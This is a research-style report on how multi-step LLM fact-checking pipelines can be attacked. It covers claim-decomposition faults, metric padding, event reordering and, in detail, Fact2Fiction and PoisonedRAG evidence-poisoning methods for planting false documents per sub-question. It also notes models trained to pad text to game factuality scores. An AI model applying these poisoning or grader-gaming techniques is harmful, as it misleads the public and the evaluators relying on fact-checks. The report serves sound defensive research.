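# Attack surfaces in multi-step LLM fact-checking pipelines

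## How a multi-step fact-checking system works and where it can be attacked

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a claim is true. Researchers took it up because false claims appear faster than journalists can check them. Much of the earlier work compared short, purpose-made claims with sentences from Wikipedia. Current systems draw evidence from the open web and use a large language model for most of the work, since it can read documents, write search queries and draft explanations.

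The simplest way to fact-check with a language model is to search for the claim, give the model the results and ask for a verdict. A multi-step system splits the claim into parts, decides what to look up and with which tool, collects documents, records what it finds and combines the partial findings. The language model it calls at these steps is its base model. The final verdict is usually "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

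Each step feeds the next, so an early fault can carry through to the verdict even if the base model reasons well about the text it receives. Some faults are accidental, but an attacker can also cause them deliberately. Because the evidence comes from the web, the attacker may not need access to the system.

### One claim from start to finish

In June 2011 an image spread online that appeared to show a 1998 letter from the actor Sean Connery to Steve Jobs, the head of Apple, rudely refusing to advertise Apple computers. Snopes, a fact-checking site, traced it to Scoopertino, a satirical site about Apple, which had made the letter to accompany an invented story dated 19 June 2011. Many people believed the letter was real, as did Business Insider, according to PolitiFact, another fact-checking site. The letter spread again after Connery died in 2020.

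*Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how a multi-step system works using the claim that Connery refused an Apple commercial in a letter. The claim is a good test because almost everything in it looks fine. The actor and the company are real, and anybody can look at the letter. The claim is false because of where the letter came from, which it doesn't mention.

The first step is decomposition. The base model splits the claim into sub-claims, which are parts of the claim or questions about it that the system checks separately. In the example of He and colleagues, one question is what type of source first published the story. Others might be whether Apple ever approached Connery, or whether anyone who worked there remembers the letter. The question about the source settles the matter, so leaving it out creates a problem at this first step.

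Next the base model plans its searches. A search for "Connery", "Apple" and "letter" will probably bring up pages that reproduce the letter, including some by people who believed it was real. A query about the letter's first publication is more likely to lead to Scoopertino. The model also has to choose a tool. The letter circulated as a picture, so a reverse image search, which finds other pages with the same image, might lead to an early copy faster than a text search.

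Every tool returns only a few documents from the evidence store, the collection (fixed in advance or gathered from the web) that the system searches. The base model reads these documents and answers the sub-claim, for example that the story first appeared on a satirical site. Documents that weren't returned can't affect the answer. The system then adds the answer to a running record, which is part of its stored context, meaning anything it keeps and reads again later.

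The aggregation step then combines the findings on sub-claims into one verdict. Suppose the record contains three findings: a letter exists and its text is a refusal, several websites describe it as real, and a satirical site published it first. The right verdict is "refuted", because the satirical origin accounts for the other two findings. A system that merely counted answers would get this wrong, since two of the three favour the claim. He et al. consider this step a safeguard because one uncorrupted answer about Scoopertino can still lead to the right verdict even when false evidence has corrupted some of the others. That holds only if the system gives the uncorrupted answer enough weight.

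Last, the system writes a justification, the explanation it publishes with the verdict. Readers need it to check the reasoning, but attackers can read it too. Fact2Fiction, an attack built by He and colleagues, uses the justification to decide which false documents to plant.

### Two designs: InFact and DEFAME

InFact follows this outline closely. It first writes out sub-questions, then answers them one at a time, using search queries for each, and combines the answers into a verdict.

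DEFAME has no fixed list of questions. Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2024), in *DEFAME*, describe a loop of six stages around a growing report:

1. The base model plans a set of actions to find the missing information.
2. The system carries them out with up to four tools: web search, image search, reverse image search, and a geolocation tool that estimates the country in which someone took a photograph.
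3. The base model summarises the useful results into the report and drops those it considers irrelevant.
4. It reasons through the claim step by step against the evidence and flags any gaps.
5. It picks a verdict. If the verdict is "not enough evidence", the system goes back to planning, for at most three rounds in all.
6. It writes a short justification from the full report.

Every call to the base model includes the current report. This lets the system build on earlier findings, but a mistake in an early summary can also reach every later stage.

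Accuracy depends heavily on repeated search. When Braun and colleagues allowed only one round, accuracy on MOCHEG, a benchmark of claims with text and image evidence, fell from 59.2% to 47.7%. Replacing the planner with a fixed schedule that ran each tool once lowered accuracy only to 58.7%, but it required considerably more computation.

The same group adapted DEFAME into InFact for a 2024 competition that required questions and answers as output, and InFact came first of 21 systems. The two systems should fail in somewhat different ways. If InFact's opening list lacks the question about who published the Connery letter, all its later searches will be for other questions. DEFAME can add the missing question in a second round, but it runs a second round only if the first ended in "not enough evidence". A document that produces a confident wrong verdict early on therefore also prevents the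 search that might have corrected it. This follows from the design, but Braun and colleagues did not test it with planted documents.

### AVeriTeC and the accuracy of current systems

Both systems have been tested on AVeriTeC, a dataset that Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) built from 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. For each claim, one annotator wrote an average of 2.6 questions and answered them from web pages, using pages older than the claim as far as possible. Another annotator then gave a verdict after seeing only the claim, questions and answers. If this verdict differed from the first annotator's, new annotators repeated the work, and if the verdicts differed again, the claim was discarded.

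The AVeriTeC benchmark provides an evidence store of roughly 1,000 web pages per claim, with useful pages mixed in among many distracting ones. When tested on AVeriTeC, DEFAME searches this store instead of Google and gets five results per search. Using the store makes experiments repeatable. It also makes attacks easier to study, because researchers can add documents to the store and leave everything else unchanged.

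The official score gives credit for a verdict only if the system's questions and answers also resemble the reference ones closely enough. Many papers instead report plain accuracy on the 500 claims of the development set, which is easier to compare. The table below combines a comparison from *ClaimCheck* (October 2025) with the figures Braun and colleagues reported for DEFAME and for its base model without any evidence.

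| System | Base model | Accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HerO | Llama 3.1 70B | 75.2% | *ClaimCheck* |
| InFact | GPT-4o | 72.4% | *ClaimCheck* |
| DEFAME | GPT-4o | 70.5% | Braun and colleagues |
| ClaimCheck | o4-mini | 67.0% | *ClaimCheck* |
| No evidence | GPT-4o | 62.1% | Braun and colleagues |
| No evidence | GPT-4o | 53.2% | *ClaimCheck* |

In the development set, 305 of the 500 claims are refuted, because journalists mostly pick doubtful claims to check. A program that always answered "refuted" would therefore score 61%. The two figures for GPT-4o without evidence are nine points apart, so DEFAME's multi-step process adds about 8 or about 17 points, depending on which is right. The base models in the table are no longer new, and a current one might well do better.

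Human annotators also disagree about verdicts. When a second group re-annotated 100 claims, Schlichtkrull and colleagues measured agreement at κ = 0.619. This statistic corrects for chance with the formula κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), where P is the share of matching verdicts and k is the number of labels. With four labels, P is about 71%, which is about as often as the best systems match the reference verdicts. The comparison is rough because the final labels went through a further check, but it suggests that some of the systems' remaining "errors" are disagreements about the label.

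A system's dependence on its evidence is easier to see with claims that the base model cannot have seen in training. Braun and colleagues collected 300 claims from fact-checks published after GPT-4o's training data ended. GPT-4o alone got 35.2% of them right, and DEFAME got 69.7%. Much of the accuracy on new claims, which presumably matter most to newsrooms, therefore comes from retrieval, so anyone who can influence retrieval can influence much of the result.

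### What an attacker can reach

Security researchers start from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For fact-checking systems, the most important part is what the attacker can change, which falls roughly into three categories: the wording of the claim, the evidence, and the system's own tools and stored context.

Anyone who writes a post controls the wording of the claim that a fact-checker will later examine. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba et al., 2025) surveys 38 attacks that use this control, from swapped letters to entire machine-written claims. Some are very simple. Rephrasing claims in a chatty, informal style cut the share of relevant documents that one Wikipedia search tool found from 90% to 72.2%. However, most of these experiments used FEVER, a benchmark of artificial claims about Wikipedia content,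 and it is unclear how far their numbers apply to a system that splits a real claim and searches the web several times.

Evidence poisoning, in which an attacker publishes false documents where the system will retrieve them, takes more effort but still doesn't require breaking into the system. According to He and colleagues, the evidence stores behind AVeriTeC draw on 397,491 sources, including platforms where any user can post. In their experiments, the researchers put false documents straight into the store, whereas an attacker on the live web would first have to get a page indexed and ranked.

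A planted document can work through instructions or through content. In prompt injection, the document contains instructions to the model, such as to output a particular verdict. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, uses the term "attack by content" for a document that contains no instructions but is false or misleading. A filter that looks for hidden commands would not flag an invented eyewitness to Connery's letter. Schlichtkrull proposes that AI agents in general fact-check what they retrieve, but this helps less when the agent under attack is the fact-checker.

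An attacker normally needs the most access to alter tools or stored context. They might tamper with a search service the system uses, or with notes it will read again. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (July 2026), includes planning, tools, memory, aggregation and evidence among the possible targets. The survey by Liu and colleagues has no category for attacks on tools or stored context. It covers attacks on claims, attacks on evidence and synthetic claim-evidence pairs. Its pipeline consists of claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification, with no planner or memory.

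An attacker with one kind of access can gain some of the effects of another. Someone who can only publish a web page cannot edit DEFAME's report directly, but if DEFAME retrieves the page and the base model summarises it, the false statement enters the report, where later calls will read it. DEFAME filters results for relevance at this point, but a well-made false document is highly relevant. The system relies on a variety of sources and the search engine's own checks for credibility, which Braun and colleagues acknowledge is a weakness.

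How much the attacker knows also matters. He and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the system's design and cannot see inside its models, but can submit a claim and read the verdict and justification. Any user of a public fact-checking bot can do the same.

### Attacks, ordinary errors and how to count them

In an attack on a fact-checking system, someone changes an input in order to get the verdict they want. Scoopertino was not doing this when it published the Connery letter. If a system today judged the letter real because its search returned only pages by people who had fallen for it, that would be an ordinary error. If somebody published ten fake recollections attributed to former Apple staff so that the system would call the letter real, that would be an attack. Both cases produce the same wrong verdict, and the same step may be at fault.

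Ordinary errors are common enough to make attacks hard to count. Braun and colleagues examined 119 image-and-text and recent claims that DEFAME had labelled differently from the benchmark. Most often, DEFAME had confused neighbouring labels such as "refuted" and "misleading". It also failed to find evidence within three rounds, made reasoning mistakes such as confusing numbers, and reached verdicts too early, for example by accepting an image that fitted the claim's text but wasn't the image in the claim. In several cases, DEFAME was right and the benchmark was wrong. None of the errors involved planted evidence, but an attacker could exploit DEFAME's tendency to accept the first matching item.

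To keep such errors out of their results, He and colleagues test an attack only on claims that the system had correctly judged as supported or refuted before the attack. This removes most of the confusion, but a few verdicts might still change without any attack because a language model's output can vary from run to run. Running the system again on clean evidence would show how many verdicts change this way.

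They report three measures. The attack success rate is the share of targeted claims whose verdict changes to the one the attacker chose, which is "supported" for a false claim and "refuted" for a true one. The system failure rate is the share of targeted claims that end with any wrong verdict, so it is at least as high as the attack success rate. The injection rate is the share of retrieved documents that were planted.

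Take ten false claims, all of which the system refuted before the attack. The attacker wants "supported". The system retrieves five documents per claim.

| Claims | Verdict after the attack | Planted documents among the five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Supported | 4 for each claim |
| 5 | Not enough evidence | 2 |
| 6 | Conflicting evidence | 2 |
| 7 to 9 | Refuted | 1 for each claim |
| 10 | Refuted | 4 |

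Four of the ten verdicts changed to the one the attacker wanted, an attack success rate of 40%. The verdicts on claims 5 and 6 were also wrong, but not in the way the attacker wanted, so the system failure rate is 60%. Of the 50 retrieved documents, 27 were planted, an injection rate of 54%. Getting planted documents retrieved does not guarantee that the attack succeeds. For claim 10, four of the five retrieved documents were false, but the verdict did not change.

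Which measure matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants an official-looking endorsement of a lie needs the verdict "supported", but "not enough evidence" may be enough for one who only wants the lie to keep circulating. In the latter case, the system failure rate is the better guide. The injection rate is also easy to confuse with the poisoning rate, which is the number of planted documents as a percentage of the clean documents held for a claim. Adding eight false documents to a store of 800 clean ones gives a poisoning rate of only 1%, yet those eight can fill most of the system's search results if they resemble its queries closely enough.

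### Whether a better base model would be enough

Wei and colleagues argue that better language models alone won't remove these weaknesses. If a system splits the claim badly, picks the wrong tool, gives too much weight to a misleading sub-claim or follows an unsafe line of reasoning, they write, "the final verdict may fail even if the base LLM is capable". In the Connery case, a model that can recognize satire won't use that ability if no search returns Scoopertino.

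This seems right as a claim about what is possible, but the evidence for how often it happens is uneven. For poisoned evidence, the survey cites Fact2Fiction, an experiment on real fact-checking systems. For tool misuse and unsafe planning (choosing a sequence of steps that leads to a wrong or harmful result, although each step may look reasonable), it relies on studies of general AI agents. Wei and colleagues reason that fact-checkers share the risk because they also depend on web search, databases and browser tools that others can manipulate. This inference is plausible, but an agent that books flights differs from a fact-checker in what its tools can do and what counts as failure.

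The base model also matters. On the 300 recent claims, DEFAME's accuracy dropped from 69.7% to 47.7% when Braun and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o mini without changing the rest of the design. A stronger model may also plan better searches and spot suspicious documents more often, so there is no sharp line between a fault in the model and a fault in the workflow. One way to separate them is to give the same base model a full and fair set of evidence in a single call. If it then refutes the Connery claim while the complete system supports it, the fault lies somewhere in the intermediate steps.

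## Splitting a claim into parts can change what is checked

If the base model drops a word while splitting the claim, the later steps can work perfectly and return a correct verdict on a different claim.

Researchers use the word "decomposition" for two different procedures. In the first, which InFact uses, the system writes questions, some of which may go beyond the claim's wording, such as who first published the Connery letter. In the second, a language model breaks a text into short statements that the text already makes, so it would never produce the question about the publisher. Most of the research on splitting errors concerns the second procedure.

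### How a split goes wrong

These invented examples each show a common fault.

| Claim | What the system checks | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The minister was the only member of her party to oppose the bill. | The minister opposed the bill. | "Only" has gone, and it may be the false part. |
| Jones met Smith the week before he resigned. | Jones met Smith. He resigned. | Nobody can tell who resigned, or search for it. |
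| The factory closed because of the new tax. | The factory closed. There is a new tax. | The factory may have closed a year before the tax began. |
| Sean Connery, the Scottish actor, wrote to Steve Jobs, the head of Apple, refusing to advertise its computers. | Connery was an actor. Connery was Scottish. Jobs headed Apple. Apple sold computers. Connery wrote the letter. | Four easy truths surround the one part that matters. |

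In the first and third rows, splitting a false claim can produce parts that are all true. In the last row, the false part remains, but it is only one of five.

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2025) manually examined cases where a system judged a whole text correctly but misjudged it after splitting it. They found missing context (including missing logical links), vague references, needlessly fine splitting and changes of meaning. In one example, a passage about the Su-57, a Russian fighter jet, ends by saying that the jet's success will depend on its performance in combat and on the needs of the Russian military. One splitting method, which aims for the smallest possible facts, produced "One factor is its performance in combat situations" and left out what it was a factor in. Another method, which keeps only verifiable statements, dropped the sentence.

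Splitting may do little damage when the splitter is careful and the text is ordinary. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a system for checking long answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual check of 120 text segments. Eleven had faulty splits: five slightly changed the meaning, three were incomplete, two left references unresolved and one produced an uninformative sub-claim. Correcting the faulty splits by hand changed the scores of those 11 segments by only 0.07 on average.

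### FActScore and padding

Much of this research grew out of a method for grading the long answers that language models write. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split each answer into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checked every one against a source such as Wikipedia. The score of an answer is

FActScore = supported facts / all facts

and a model's score is the average over the answers it gives. When human annotators did the checking, ChatGPT's biographies scored 58.3%, with about 35 facts per biography.

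The formula assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every fact counts equally. The last assumption is the troublesome one, because a biography that falsely says its subject committed a murder loses no more points than one that gets his birth year wrong. Min and colleagues also point out that the score doesn't penalize omissions, so a model can score higher by writing less.

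The writer can also raise the score by adding trivial truths. Suppose an answer contains ten facts and the source supports six, for a score of 0.60. If the writer adds ten trivial truths, such as that the subject is a person and had parents, the source supports 16 of 20 facts and the score rises to 0.80, although the four unsupported statements remain. Adding thirty instead would bring the score to 36/40, or 0.90. In general, adding k trivial truths changes the score from s/n to (s + k)/(n + k), which approaches 1 as k grows.

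Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained one version of Mistral-7B, a small language model, to fill biographies with trivial facts and another to repeat easy facts. They then scored both models' output with and without CORE, a filter they designed to counter padding.

| Biographies by Mistral-7B | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Full of trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
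| Full of repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |

Even GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, reached 82.2% with trivial facts. In another test, Jiang and colleagues added false statements and then padding to biographies, and the corrupted versions could score higher than the clean originals.

Padding a text to raise its FActScore is an attack on the grading method. The attacker is either the text's writer or a developer who trains a model to score well. The developer need not have bad intent, since rewarding a high FActScore may produce padding the developer didn't ask for.

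Whether padding would also work on a fact-checker depends on how the system combines its findings. Trivial truths don't help if the system requires support for every part. Hu and colleagues avoided that rule because one mistaken check would then make a true claim fail. They used the harmonic mean of the parts' scores and counted a text as supported if the result was above 0.5. A claim with one true part scoring 0.95 and one false part scoring 0.1 has a harmonic mean of 0.18, so it fails. Adding eight trivial truths that also score 0.95 raises the mean to 0.51, so the claim passes. This example is only arithmetic, and a system such as DEFAME lets the base model weigh the evidence instead of averaging. A model might well ignore the padding, but checking the padding still uses up searches.

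### Phrases without factual content

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six methods of grading whether a summary agrees with its source document. They added text containing no new facts to each summary, either the unfinished phrase "the document discusses" or a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document. For four of the methods, all of which use specially trained models, this raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting real errors did. In an example they picked for effect, the score of a summary about the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76.

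Padding works by changing the fraction, whereas these phrases seem to work by matching superficial patterns that the grading models have learned to associate with accurate summaries. The phrases barely affected the grades from GPT-4o-mini, which Ramprasad and Wallace only prompted to grade the summaries, but the model tended to rely on prior knowledge. It rarely rated an unsupported summary above a supported one, but the rate rose from 0.2% to 3.1% when the source document contradicted well-known facts.

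The experiments with trained graders are now mostly of historical interest for fact-checking, because current systems tend to prompt a general language model, and the phrases had little effect on the one that Ramprasad and Wallace tested. Padding remains more relevant. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt FActScore with openly available models but kept its formula and the assumption that all facts have equal weight. A better model can check each fact more reliably, but this doesn't lower a score padded with trivial facts that are true.

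### Filtering out the padding

CORE works between the splitting and the checking. It keeps a set of sub-claims, most of which must follow from the original text, and never keeps two if one follows from the other. "She was a pilot" and "she was a military pilot" therefore count once. To deal with trivial facts, it gives each sub-claim c a weight of roughly

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

where H is a list of statements that are true of almost anybody in the relevant field, such as that the person exists or is famous. If the list makes c nearly certain, P is close to 1 and the weight is close to 0. A surprising statement gets a large weight. CORE then picks the permitted set with the highest total weight, and the score counts only that set.

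The table above shows that the filter works well against the padding it was built for. Honest text also scored lower, with ordinary medical answers falling from 83.4% to 71.3% under a related scoring method. Jiang and colleagues had no human judgements to compare with, so it is hard to know how much of that drop was deserved. They also warn that the filter depends on the models that judge whether one statement follows from another.

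A further problem for fact-checking is that an informative sub-claim may still be irrelevant to the verdict. The sub-claim that the Connery letter is dated 1998 is specific, so CORE would probably keep it, but it doesn't help establish who wrote the letter. The filter doesn't account for which part decides the claim.

### Measuring the quality of a split

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) applied several splitting methods to the same biographies, which 12 language models had each written of 500 people. The FActScore changed with the splitting method. A low score could therefore come from the model that wrote the biography or from the method that split it.

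To tell the two apart, they proposed DecompScore, the average number of sub-claims per biography that the original sentences support. It compares sub-claims only with the biography, not with Wikipedia, so a false sub-claim counts if the biography states it. Their own method, which used examples they had split by hand, scored 42.3, while the lowest-scoring method scored 20.0. One method that relied on grammatical analysis produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about a mathematician's two degrees.

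Wanner and colleagues prefer the method with the highest DecompScore, provided that reading its output supports that choice, because more supported sub-claims usually mean finer and more complete coverage. That makes sense for finding errors in a long biography. But DecompScore, like FActScore, would rise if a supported sub-claim were repeated in other words. A high count also doesn't guarantee that the decisive statement is among those counted.

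They also recommend discarding any sub-claim that the original text doesn't support. This is easy to do and removed only 1.2 of the 43.5 sub-claims per biography that their own method produced. It catches invented material but not a missing "only" or "because", since the shortened statement still follows from the original. Catching those omissions requires also checking that the sub-claims together imply the whole claim. For example, "the factory closed" and "there is a new tax" don't imply that one caused the other.

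### When splitting helps and when it hurts

A system could also check a claim without splitting it. Hu and colleagues compared checking a text whole with checking it in parts, using three splitting methods and several checking models. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%. The WICE texts are single claims from Wikipedia, and the FELM texts are longer answers by ChatGPT.

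| Texts | Checking model | Whole | VeriScore split | Wice split | FActScore split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WICE | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| WICE | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

On the short claims, splitting mostly helped the weak checker a little and hurt the strong one by up to nine points. On the longer answers, the results were mixed, and the finest split did worst with both checkers.

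Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Short statements are easier to check, but each split and each extra search can introduce noise. They write the gain from splitting as

gain = A(parts) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

where A is the checker's accuracy, e is the chance that noise spoils a single search, and E is the combined noise from splitting and from all the searches. Suppose E is 15% and e is 5%. A weak checker whose accuracy rises from 60% on whole claims to 75% on parts goes from 57% to about 64% overall. A strong checker that improves only from 88% to 91% drops from about 84% to 77%. These figures are made up, and Hu and colleagues didn't measure the noise terms separately, so the formula is an explanation of the pattern rather than a way to predict it.

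One experiment tested the trade-off in splitting by building texts of one to nine sentences and telling the model exactly how many parts to produce. For single sentences, the F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false detections) fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. Splitting a text into more parts than it has sentences never gave the best result.

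One tested remedy is to have a model look for splitting errors and then revise the split. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, this raised the FActScore method's result on FELM from 57.9% to 67.0%. The gain is large, but the new result is less than two points above the result without splitting. On political claims, the same step added only half a point.

Other studies also found that splitting claims more finely doesn't always improve checking. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change in GPT-4's results when it checked claims in parts, at two to four times the cost. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that checking models don't always do best with the smallest facts, and trained a small add-on to choose how finely to split claims for a given checker. Splitting too little can also cause errors. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*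 (2026), a recurring error was to leave a complex claim whole and then accept it on evidence for only part of it.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a claim improved results only when each sub-claim came with evidence chosen for it. When every sub-claim came with the same evidence for the whole claim, results on two datasets were no better than without splitting.

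It is unclear how far this applies to InFact, because Hu and colleagues used only the verdicts "supported" and "unsupported" and didn't test systems that turn a claim into questions. A good question can add something the claim left out, which a literal split can't do. Their checkers are also old. If the explanation is right, though, stronger base models should gain even less from splitting short claims literally, while the extra searches would still add noise.

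### True parts that make a false story

Even a complete and accurate list of sub-claims can miss a lie conveyed by the order of events. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example about a couple, Mike and Amy. In the true version, Mike is violent, the two break up, and Amy later goes out with John. The false version puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence. Each event happened, so a system that checks them one at a time will find support for all of them.

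The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 summaries of novels and television episodes, each with four false versions. To make these, a language model listed the events of a true summary in order, a program shuffled them, and the model then wrote a new story in which each event followed the one before. The degree of shuffling is the number of pairs of events in the wrong order divided by the total number of pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n events. Swapping two neighbours in a list of five events can reverse cause and effect, but it puts only one of the ten pairs in the wrong order. This gives a score of 0.1, which falls in the hardest category.

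Zheng and colleagues then had various methods score the true and false versions against the source. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a true version scores higher than a false one, so 50% is no better than chance.

| Method, all using GPT-4o-mini | AUC |
|---|---|
| FActScore, separate facts | 50.45% |
| Whole text at once | 64.23% |
| DoveScore, separate facts and their order | 65.25% |

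FActScore was useless here, as expected of a method that does not check order. The same model did much better when it was given the whole text, so splitting removed information that the model could partly use.

DoveScore, a proposed repair, separates events from facts that have no place in time, checks both kinds, and multiplies the events' score by a score for their order. It easily beats FActScore but barely beats reading the whole text, and it reached only 57.87% in the hardest category. Part of the reason is that the formula again gives equal weight, this time to pairs of events. If a text has five true events and one swapped pair, the order score and the total are both 0.9, even if the swap puts the blame on the wrong person.

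MontageLie is a constructed attack on grading methods. Its lies are machine-written, in English, and about fiction, and each comes with the full source text, which a fact-checker on the open web wouldn't have. A current model might do far better than GPT-4o-mini, but it would still need to receive the whole text.

*Lying with Truths* (2026) later applied the idea to news. One AI agent arranges true fragments about a real event into a misleading story, another cuts the story into posts and chooses their order, and fake accounts publish them. The agent that reads the feed draws the false connection itself. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), which studies the same procedure, distinguishes whether each fragment is true, whether the fragments together support the conclusion, and whether the reader accepts it. A checker that splits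 the story into separate facts tests only whether each fragment is true. The attacks targeted agents interpreting a news feed, so their relevance to dedicated fact-checkers is an inference.

### Exploiting ordinary errors

Padding, empty phrases and reordered events are attacks in the sense that somebody writes the text to get a better score than it deserves. Dropped qualifiers, lost pronouns and excessive splitting are errors, which Hu and colleagues, Wanner and colleagues and *VetScore* all studied without an attacker.

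An attacker who writes the claim could still exploit splitting faults by putting the false part into a word that splitters tend to drop, or by surrounding it with checkable trivia. If the fact-checker is public, they can also submit several wordings and keep the one that works. As a rough guide, 9% of the splits in *VetScore* were faulty. If faults occurred independently at that rate, the chance of at least one among ten wordings would be 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. This isn't an estimate of how often such an attack would succeed, because most of those faults would be harmless and veterinary answers differ from political rumours. But it shows why an average error rate on honest text is a poor guide to safety when an attacker can choose the text.

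The split can also help an attacker who doesn't change the claim. An attacker who can guess the sub-claims knows what the system will search for and can plant a false document for each, as Fact2Fiction does.

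## Planting evidence for each part of a claim: the Fact2Fiction experiments

Suppose an attacker wants a fact-checking system to support the claim about the Connery letter. Publishing false documents that say Connery wrote it works fairly well against a system that searches for the whole claim. But a system that splits the claim may also ask where the letter first appeared, which a document about Connery's refusal doesn't answer. Fact2Fiction therefore plants a false answer to each question the system is likely to ask.

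### False documents about the whole claim

Fact2Fiction builds on the attack in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which targets retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system fetches documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, such as "Who runs OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook", and plants a text among the documents. For the attack to work, the search must return that text for the question, and the model must give the false answer after reading it.

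These conditions can conflict. A text that merely repeats the question matches the search perfectly but contains no false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore join two pieces:

planted text = S + I

In PoisonedRAG, part I of the planted text contains the false information, and part S makes the text resemble the question. PoisonedRAG first writes I so that a model that reads it alone gives the wrong answer, and then adds S. When He and colleagues used PoisonedRAG to attack fact-checkers, they used the claim itself as S.

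Zou and colleagues planted five such texts per question in a database of 2,681,468 clean ones. Without access to the search component or the language model, they got the answer they wanted for 97% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset. A large database is little protection if the search ranks texts only by similarity to the question, because the planted texts just need to rank above the few clean texts most similar to it.

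The Fact2Fiction paper tests PoisonedRAG against DEFAME, InFact and a system called Simple, which searches once for the whole claim and gives the results to the base model. At a poisoning rate of 8%, the attack succeeded on 57.4% of claims against Simple, 42.4% against DEFAME and 45.3% against InFact.

Fact2Fiction gives two reasons for the drop. A search for the answer to a specific question is less likely to return documents about the whole claim, and any it does return don't answer the question. The first reason seems to apply mostly to InFact. Planted documents made up 88.1% of what Simple retrieved, 83.9% for DEFAME and 63.2% for InFact. DEFAME read nearly as much false material as Simple but gave the attacker's verdict much less often.

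*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the results for a query. On DEFAME, the planted texts easily outnumbered the correct ones on average, but a single search that finds the correct answer can still decide the verdict. For example, if four searches about the Connery letter return only fakes and a fifth finds Scoopertino, the injection rate is at least 80%, but the verdict may still be right.

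### How Fact2Fiction plans its documents

The attacker first submits the claim and reads the verdict and justification. A language model then plans the attack in four steps.

Fact2Fiction first writes up to ten questions about the claim, as a fact-checker would. These don't have to match the system's own questions exactly, because a false document about who first published the letter is relevant to almost any question about the letter's origin. He and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know how the system works, but they write questions in the same way InFact does, so the attacker's guesses about InFact's questions are better informed than that assumption suggests. DEFAME has no fixed list of questions, so success against it is better evidence that a rough guess is enough.

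Next, the model plans false answers to all the questions together before it writes any documents, because answers planned separately could contradict each other. For instance, one document might say a newspaper first printed the Connery letter and another that it came from Apple's archive.

At this step, the justification shows the attacker what the false answers have to overcome. Fact2Fiction gives the example of a claim that a new food bill in New Zealand bans gardening. The system had refuted it because the bill put only minor limits on community gardening and let people grow food for themselves. An attacker who hadn't read this might plant the answer that the bill restricts gardening. The system could accept that answer and still refute the claim, since its justification already allowed for some restrictions. The targeted answer instead describes made-up registration rules so strict that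 they limit private gardening too, which contradicts the reason for the verdict.

The third step divides the available documents among the questions. The model gives each question a weight from 0 to 10 for its importance in the justification. In the New Zealand example, whether the bill bans gardening matters more than how the public reacted to it. With m documents to plant, question k gets

m_k = ⌈m × w_k / (sum of all weights)⌉

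where w_k is its weight and the brackets mean rounding up. With eight documents and weights of 5, 3 and 2, the calculation is:

| Weight | Share of eight documents | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 × 5/10 = 4.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 × 3/10 = 2.4 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 × 2/10 = 1.6 | 2 |
| Total | 8.0 | 9 |

The formula allocates nine documents, one more than the budget of eight. Rounding to the nearest whole number would have given 4, 2 and 2, which adds up to eight. The surplus can grow with more questions, but it always stays below the number of questions. He and colleagues don't explain what happens to it. Their smallest test allowed at most one document per claim, whereas the formula would give one to every question with a weight above zero, so their program presumably trims the total.

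Finally, the model predicts up to five search queries for each question. The attacker puts one randomly chosen query in front of each false text, which has at most 30 words. This is the same technique as S in PoisonedRAG, except that the query matches the search for one part of the claim. A document about the origin of the Connery letter would therefore open with a query somebody might type to find it.

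### How often the attacks succeeded

The attacks targeted only claims that the system had judged correctly before the attack: 269 of AVeriTeC's 500 development claims for DEFAME, 274 for InFact and 265 for Simple. The three sets aren't identical, so small differences between the systems' results mean little. Each claim came with 823 clean documents on average, so a poisoning rate of 1% means about eight planted documents and 8% means about 66. Every search returned the five documents closest in meaning to the query. The attacker and the fact-checking systems all used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024.

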